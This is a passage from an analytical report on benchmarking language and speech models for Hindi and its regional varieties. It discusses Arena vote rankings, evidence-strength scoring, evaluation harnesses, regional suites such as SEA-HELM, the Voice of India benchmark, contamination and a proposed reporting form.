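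The exams differ between countries, so subject matter may explain some of this variation. A single score for Chinese or Spanish would still hide the variation. Nobody has published a similar comparison of Hindi exam questions from, say, Bihar and Rajasthan, which would require a record of which state each question came from.

### What Arena votes add

Exam scores measure whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Votes on Arena (formerly LMArena) can also reflect its style and command of the language, which users care about too. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 votes with a clear winner and 19,000 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages.

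They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating r and estimates the chance that one beats another from the difference:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B) ÷ 400))

Moondra and colleagues fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 others to votes grouped by language, language family and task. The five highest-rated models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between the overall ranking and the language-family rankings. Grok-4 came third overall but last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading.

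Language probably affects people's preferences, but the study probably exaggerates how much. Some groups have as few as 50 votes, so each of the 52 models appears fewer than two times on average, and a model that loses its only comparison can fall to the bottom. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and a ranking based on few votes can fit them well by chance. Random groups of votes produced less extreme ratings than language groups did, which supports a real effect of language if the random groups were equally small.

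Some of the rankings also order models that no voter compared with each other. For creative writing in Italian, one user preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 mini, and another preferred o3 to an Amazon model. Nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but the Bradley–Terry model still ranked all four.

The paper also argues that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because for each of them another user made the opposite choice between the same two models. This is less striking than it sounds, because 72% of votes would cancel if 64% of users preferred the better model in each pair and 36% preferred the other. Arena also tends to pair models of similar strength, so close results are common by design.

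Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the single ranking with a small set of rankings. With five rankings, at least one predicted the winner with reasonable confidence for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But if the ratings were far enough apart, you could take any ranking and its exact reverse, and one or the other could predict nearly every vote, so the 96% is weak evidence that users fall into five groups with distinct preferences.

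Using more than one model can still make sense. In the invented example, a service could send Hinglish messages to B and everything else to A. Its weighted score would be 0.5 × 82 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 71, 3 points better than A alone, and calculating it requires no dialect result for B. This gain would depend on software that reliably recognises Hinglish and on B's lead in Hinglish being real.

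The newest models in the Arena data date from July 2025, so a buyer can't use the votes to find the best current model for Hindi. The data are still a reason to look at Hindi votes separately, if there are enough of them. The study's broader language families are a poor substitute, since the family that includes Bengali and Gujarati also includes Kurdish and Tajik.

### Scoring the evidence for a language

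A ranking can look stable only because it is based on a single test. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, found this problem in Slavic languages. Embedding models convert text into lists of numbers for searching or sorting. On one Slovene task, a model received a perfect consistency score because the leaderboard had only one dataset and so could produce only one ranking.

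The researchers propose an Evidence Strength Score to accompany such results. For each language and task, it is the mean of four numbers:

ESS = (A + D + R + C) ÷ 4

- **A, availability**, is the number of datasets divided by five, up to a maximum of 1.
- **D, diversity**, is the number of independent groups of datasets divided by the number of datasets. Datasets go in the same group if models' scores on them have a correlation above 0.9.
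- **R** is 1 if there are at least two groups, so that researchers can check whether different ways of combining scores change the ranking. Otherwise it is 0.
- **C** is 1 if there are at least two groups and one of them contains several datasets, so that researchers can also swap one dataset for another. Otherwise it is 0.

The score for a language is the mean over eight tasks, and a task with no dataset counts as zero. Macedonian has one dataset for each of three tasks, which earn (0.2 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.30 each. A fourth task has three datasets in a single group and earns 0.23. The other four tasks have none, so the total is:

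(3 × 0.30 + 0.23) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.14

| Language | Tasks with a dataset | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 8 of 8 | 0.49 |
| Polish | 7 of 8 | 0.42 |
| Bulgarian | 7 of 8 | 0.29 |
| Slovak | 5 of 8 | 0.17 |
| Macedonian | 4 of 8 | 0.14 |

This score measures how much evidence there is, so it makes sense to count a missing test as zero. But giving model B a performance score of zero for its missing dialect test would treat a lack of evidence as a failure.

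The formula has some odd effects. One dataset gives a score of 0.30, but adding a second that ranks models in much the same way lowers the score to 0.23, even though the evidence is no weaker. Four independent datasets give 0.70, while four that form only two groups give 0.83. The score also does not account for how many questions each dataset has, or whether people wrote them in the language or software translated them. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues warn against reading the score as a measure of statistical confidence. The score is more useful for spotting languages with very little evidence than for comparing two languages with similar scores.

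Where the researchers had enough data to compare ways of combining scores, the choice made little difference. In the Slavic languages, fifteen methods ranked the models almost identically. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covered five languages in detail, including Hindi. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the most consistent leader in two kinds of classification task in all five. But 798 of the 1,037 languages on the leaderboard in that paper had only one dataset, so for most languages nobody could check whether a second test would rank the models differently.

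## Proposals for shared evaluation standards

A buyer who compares models for Hindi speakers often has to combine scores from tests that different teams ran with different settings. Sarkale noted in *The Present State of Indic LLM evaluations* (2024) that developers had no central platform for finding the best current models for Indian languages. Watts and colleagues built Pariksha partly because popular benchmarks had leaked into training data and because they found other teams' tests hard to repeat.

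Proposals for a common standard differ in what they want people to share:

| What people would share | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software and settings | Two teams can run a test in the same way | Which varieties the test contains |
| Test items | All models face the same questions | Whether a model saw the questions in training |
| Reporting rules | Readers can see what a score covers | Who will write the missing tests |
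| An institution that runs the tests | Developers no longer grade their own models | The institution's own choices and interests |

### Software and settings

*EKA-EVAL* (Sinha, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source evaluation harness from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar and the company Soket AI. The harness runs more than 55 existing benchmarks, 23 of them multilingual, including MILU, Belebele and FLORES. Users can choose a model and its tests on a web page without writing code. The software saves the settings and the version of each benchmark with the results, so another team can repeat the run.

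Eleven computer science researchers tried EKA-EVAL and five older harnesses. They set up EKA-EVAL in about half the time of the next fastest. They also ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the same tests with each harness. The table shows its scores on WinoGrande and on PIQA, a two-option test of practical common sense. HELM, one of the older harnesses, produced no usable results.

| Harness | WinoGrande | PIQA |
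|---|---|---|
| EKA-EVAL | 66.5% | 77.5% |
| indic-eval | 65.8% | 78.7% |
| lm-eval-harness | 65.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenCompass | 61.1% | 73.3% |
| FreeEval | 60.0% | 54.5% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that EKA-EVAL's scores agree closely with those from established tools. That is fair for most of their table, but the tools' PIQA scores for the same model range over 24 points. FreeEval's score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so someone using it would conclude that the model had almost no common sense. Only EKA-EVAL and indic-eval could run the two Indian-language tests in the comparison. Their scores differed by 3.4 points on one test and 1.5 on the other, in opposite directions, which is little more than the variation between runs.

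Sharing settings can also spread mistakes. EKA-EVAL's sample configuration for an Indian-language version of ARC, the school science test, limits each reply to ten tokens, which is enough to name an option but not to reason first. If many teams copied this setting, they would all underrate models that reason before answering, and their agreement would make the low scores look reliable.

The same configuration lists English, Hindi and nine other Indian languages, but no regional variety of Hindi. Users can add their own datasets, so a team could use this software to test models in Bhojpuri once it had the questions.

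### Regional suites

A regional suite goes further than a harness because its maintainers decide which tests count. EuroEval began as a Scandinavian project by a researcher at the Alexandra Institute in Denmark. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the original version, which had four tasks and a public leaderboard. AI Singapore, a national research programme, leads SEA-HELM (Susanto, Hulagadri et al., 2025), a suite for Southeast Asia. *AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 African languages with 22 existing datasets.

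| Suite | Languages | Choice of tasks | Treatment of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-EVAL | Differ by benchmark | The user picks from a list | The user can add data |
| EuroEval | 18 European languages | Existing and new tests of understanding, knowledge and grammar | Includes some machine-translated and model-written tests |
| SEA-HELM | 7 | Native tests where possible, otherwise mostly human translations | Omits a task in languages that have no test for it |
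| AfroBench | 64 | 15 tasks, from classifying text to maths | Differs by dataset |

None of the four seems to require scores for dialects. A suite can also give poor tests more authority by including them. EuroEval's Icelandic section includes machine-translated versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, the kind of test in which Ingimundarson and colleagues found few or no valid items. EuroEval labels some tests "unofficial", but its software still lets people run them.

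SEA-HELM has the most detailed rules. Native speakers help plan and build each dataset, and the instructions to the model are in the language being tested. But the first version used a machine-translated Tamil test of whether one statement follows from another. It also tested grammar only in Indonesian and Tamil, and culture only in Filipino, so the overall scores did not cover the same abilities in every language.

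*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's report on its own language models, describes the current version of SEA-HELM. The software runs every prompt eight times per model and averages the results. To estimate the margin of error, it draws 2,000 random samples of the prompts, recalculates the score for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those scores. It corrects scores for guessing, then combines task scores into a score for each ability, ability scores into a score for each language, and language scores into a regional score.

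The regional score is a simple average of the language scores. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 65.4 in Indonesian and 3.2 in Burmese, but its regional score of 46.9 could be mistaken for moderate ability in every language. AI Singapore publishes the separate scores, so readers can see these differences and check the report's claims. According to the report's text, both new models improved on their Nemotron 3 baselines in all seven languages, but its table shows that the smaller model's Thai score fell slightly, from 62.9 to 62.6.

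One of SEA-HELM's scoring rules would be useful for Hindi. In its test of following instructions, Susanto and colleagues reduce a model's score if it replies in the wrong language:

adjusted score = accuracy × share of replies in the right language

A model that follows 80% of the instructions but replies in the right language 90% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. For a Bhojpuri test, the rule would need a language detector that can distinguish Bhojpuri from Hindi. A detector that labelled both as Hindi would give full credit to a model that never wrote Bhojpuri.

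### Voice of India

The best example of a shared Indian benchmark that includes regional varieties is Voice of India, which tests speech recognition. Josh Talks, a digital media platform, developed it with AI4Bharat and released it as the India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026).

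*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of unscripted phone conversations recorded across India. It has 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. The team grouped districts into 139 clusters with similar dialects and took more speech from clusters with larger populations. Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi and Maithili have their own scores. The table shows error rates after allowing for accepted differences in spelling.

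| System | Hindi | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 17.6% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 32.9% | 36.0% | No score |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 20.3% | 23.5% | No score |
| IndicConformer | 8.2% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 45.2% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

Amazon's speech transcription system made slightly fewer errors than ElevenLabs' in Hindi but far more in Bhojpuri, so a buyer who relied on the Hindi results would have chosen the worse system for Bhojpuri speakers. This is direct evidence that rankings in Hindi may not hold for a related variety, although it comes from transcription rather than question answering.

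For systems that have no Bhojpuri setting, Bhogale and colleagues set the language to Hindi, following the census classification. This shows what a Bhojpuri speaker would get in practice. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) instead leaves a result blank when a system does not support the language, as with Bhojpuri for IndicConformer, AI4Bharat's open speech model. Both approaches are reasonable, but readers need to know which one a table uses.

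On 4 August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched a broader Voice of India platform. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), it is meant to evaluate language models, document processing, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning in addition to speech. The results published so far, including a detailed August report on ElevenLabs' system, seem to cover only speech, so the platform can't yet help someone choose a Hindi chatbot.

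### Votes, government plans and international tests

AI4Bharat also runs a public voting site modelled on Arena, as Khan explains in *Indic LLM-Arena* (2025). Users can ask questions in any language or mix of languages. The site accepts speech and helps people type Indian languages in Latin letters, so it could collect everyday questions that exams leave out.

When Khan wrote in November 2025, people could already vote on text answers. AI4Bharat promised to publish a leaderboard once it had enough votes, to rank models separately by language, subject and task, and to release anonymised data and code. Separate Hindi rankings would help buyers, but they would hide the same gaps as other Hindi scores unless the site also recorded dialect and script.

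In June 2026, Shaastra reported that AI4Bharat was also developing IndicLLMSuite, a set of fixed benchmarks for the Indian context.

Government plans are less specific. Participants at a discussion of Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, agreed that India needs a nationally coordinated evaluation framework, possibly with a single leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Democracy Leveraging the Bhashini Stack*. At the New Delhi summit, AI companies made voluntary commitments on multilingual evaluation. These will help Bhojpuri speakers only if companies test Bhojpuri and publish the results.

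National AI safety institutes have tested models together. A 2025 exercise led by Singapore covered ten languages, including Telugu but not Hindi. It examined whether models' safeguards worked across languages, so it would not have shown which model gives the most useful answers.

### Open and private test items

In IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, the IBM engineer Michal Shmueli-Scheuer argues that open benchmarks make progress transparent and reproducible. Anyone can check an open benchmark for wrong answer keys, clumsy translations and sentences in the wrong dialect, but its questions can also end up in models' training data (contamination).

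Bhogale and colleagues argue that public tests encourage developers to fit their systems to the test, and they see signs of this in FLEURS, a public speech benchmark. On Tamil, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on FLEURS and 64.2% on Voice of India. Sarvam Audio had an error rate of 14.2% on both.

Comparing results on FLEURS and Voice of India gives only weak evidence of contamination, because the recordings are so different. FLEURS has people reading Wikipedia sentences aloud in good conditions, while Voice of India has phone conversations. A system could do badly on the phone calls even if it had never trained on FLEURS.

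A better check would use new items made in the same way as the public ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on a public set and 80% on the new set. An older model, which its developer trained before the public set appeared, scores 70% and 68%. Its 2-point drop gives a rough estimate of how much harder the new items are:

estimated effect of contamination = (90 − 80) − (70 − 68) = 8 points

The estimate assumes that harder items affect both models equally, and it needs a margin of error. For a small dialect, the main obstacle would be finding people to write a second set of items.

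Josh Talks keeps most of Voice of India private and plans to publish a small sample in each language. This should slow contamination, but it also makes some puzzling details hard for outsiders to resolve.

Accounts differ on who decided which spellings count as correct. Josh Talks credits native-speaking linguists. Bhogale and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the systems under test, proposed the alternatives and removed invalid ones, and that people reviewed some doubtful cases. Gemini 3 Flash did not come first in any language, so any advantage was limited, but the list could still favour the spellings that model tends to produce.

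The scores also changed between April and August. These are the error rates in Bhojpuri:

| System | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 15.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 36.0% | 27.6% |
| IndicConformer | 35.4% | 30.3% |

The August figures come from Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). A change in the scoring or the selection of recordings seems more likely than four developers all having improved their systems. The August report lists 13,739 Urdu recordings, for example, compared with 14,709 in April. The new scores may well be more accurate, but comparing ElevenLabs' August score with Gemini's April score would wrongly suggest that ElevenLabs was ahead in Bhojpuri.

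Private items may also reach model providers. Josh Talks says that no provider sees the held-out audio, but 11 of the 14 systems in the paper are commercial services, which must receive a recording to transcribe it. The team also gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct transcripts when asking it for alternative spellings. Contracts may bar the companies from training on this material, so a private benchmark's maintainers should publish the terms under which they shared its items.

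A testing body could combine the two approaches by publishing a sample of items, letting an outside team inspect the rest, and releasing old items when it replaces them. It can also publish each model's result on every item without revealing the item. Josh Talks has released results for individual recordings in six languages, including Hindi, Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. Outsiders can use such results to calculate margins of error and compare two systems on the same material.

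### Testers who also build models

Many organisations that write tests for Indian and other Asian languages also build models. AI4Bharat helped build four models for speech, translation and text recognition that were released in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). AI Singapore evaluates its SEA-LION models with its own SEA-HELM. BharatGen, whose team produced the BhashaBench tests of Devane and colleagues, trains text, speech and vision models, Shaastra reports.

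Groups that build both models and benchmarks have good reasons to do so. Few teams know the languages well, and developers need tests to improve their models. But even an honest developer may choose tasks that its model handles well, or use the benchmark to decide when to stop training.

Voice of India offers a way to look for such an effect. AI4Bharat's IndicConformer wrote the first draft of the transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili, and people then corrected them. Other models wrote the drafts in the remaining 11 languages. IndicConformer had the lowest or second-lowest error rate in each of its four languages, but ranked between fourth and eighth in the other 11.

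People correcting a transcript may leave a doubtful word as the software wrote it, which would favour the system that produced the draft. IndicConformer's rank could also have other explanations. Fewer rival systems support some of those four languages, and the team may have chosen IndicConformer because it was already good at them. Six rounds of human checks should also have removed most errors. The team could test for bias by having people transcribe a few hundred recordings from scratch and seeing whether IndicConformer's rank changes.

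Funding creates a similar problem. Google provides cloud credits for Indic LLM-Arena, although AI4Bharat is to run it independently, according to NE Herald's *Expanding AI infrastructure in India*. Google also makes models that people would expect the arena to include. The arena hides the models' names from voters, which protects against bias from brand loyalty, but its operators still decide which models to include and which votes to discard.

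Model builders who write tests can declare their interests, keep their own models out of the work on reference answers, and let an outside group run the final comparison. This is more practical than banning them from writing tests, which would leave many languages with no tests.

### A one-page reporting form

Teams can agree on what to report even if they use different questions and software. The form below combines the useful practices above with the checks from earlier sections. The example describes an invented test.

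| Field | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Name, version and date | Bhojpuri Health Questions, version 1.1, November 2026 |
| Variety and script | Region, register and spelling policy | Everyday Bhojpuri from three districts of Bihar; Devanagari and Latin script; writers' own spelling |
| Source and authors | Native or translated; who wrote and checked the items | 40 native speakers wrote them; two nurses checked them |
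| Items per cell | Distinct questions for each variety, subject and task | 400 open health questions: 200 per script |
| Access | Public and private items; which companies have received them | 50 public, 350 private; sent to four companies whose terms bar training on them |
| Model and settings | Version, date, prompt language, examples, reasoning effort, length limit, number of runs | Model X, 20 November; prompts in Bhojpuri; no examples; reasoning on; 8,000 tokens; three runs |
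| Scoring | Marking guide and rule for replies in the wrong variety | Share of answers that are safe and useful; separate count of replies in standard Hindi |
| Judge checks | Agreement between people, and between people and the judge, in this variety | Kappa of 0.61 between people and 0.35 with the judge, so people marked every answer |
| Results | Score and margin for each variety and script | Devanagari: 68% ± 6; Latin: 59% ± 7 |
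| Interests | Who paid, and whether the testers build or sell a tested model | A state health department paid; the testers build no models |
| Untested cells | Needs that the test leaves out | Magahi, Maithili, spoken questions, farming, legal advice |

The row for untested cells comes from the audit's coverage table and should list only those the intended users need. Operators who know their service's mix of messages can add the share of messages in each cell.

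A team that has kept good records can fill in most of the form quickly. The judge check takes the most work, and a team that skips it should write "not checked" rather than omit the row. Developers of general models could use the same form in their model cards, with one column for each variety they tested.

A form makes false or missing entries easier to spot, particularly if the team also publishes its results for each item, but it can't prove that the entries are true.

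### Whether one standard would favour standard Hindi

A national standard could worsen the neglect of dialects. A committee would probably start with existing tests, which are mostly in standard Hindi, and give the language one column on a leaderboard. Developers would then train their models to score well in that column. Once the scores were high, funders might conclude that Hindi needed no more work, and Magahi speakers would be worse off than if nobody had claimed to measure Hindi as a whole.

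Automatic filters can have the same effect, much as MILU's could remove romanised Hindi. The Voice of India team used language detection to remove mislabelled recordings, and a detector trained on standard Hindi could discard strongly regional speech. The remaining Hindi would be easier to recognise, so the scores would overstate how well systems work for many speakers. Bhogale and colleagues report error rates below 10% across most of the Hindi belt, but their figures don't show how much regional speech the filter removed. A team could check by having local people listen to a sample of the rejected recordings.

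Supporters of a shared standard can answer that developers already favour standard Hindi without one. In 2025 the main published Hindi scores came from translated exam questions, because developers were free to choose them. By contrast, the shared test Voice of India scores Bhojpuri separately, which revealed that Sarvam Audio, the best system in Hindi, makes about four times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi.

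This answer works only for the varieties that a standard names. Voice of India has no separate scores for Magahi, Awadhi or Haryanvi, and a longer list would still leave some out. Test makers also can't assume that results for a named variety apply to its neighbours. Nielsen found that training in one of Danish, Swedish and Norwegian helped models considerably with the others, but much less with Icelandic and Faroese, which belong to the same family. Researchers would have to measure which varieties of Hindi are like Danish, Swedish and Norwegian in this respect.

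A standard that fixes the reporting form but lets local teams choose the questions avoids much of the problem. A group in Gaya could write a Magahi test about the things people there ask, and readers could still see how the test itself compares with one from Delhi. The two scores would not be directly comparable, so a national body might add a small set of matched questions in every variety to allow direct comparison.

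The evaluation standard could also require developers that have tested only standard written Hindi to label their score "standard Hindi in Devanagari". They could use the label "Hindi" only if they also reported separate results for regional, romanised and mixed varieties.
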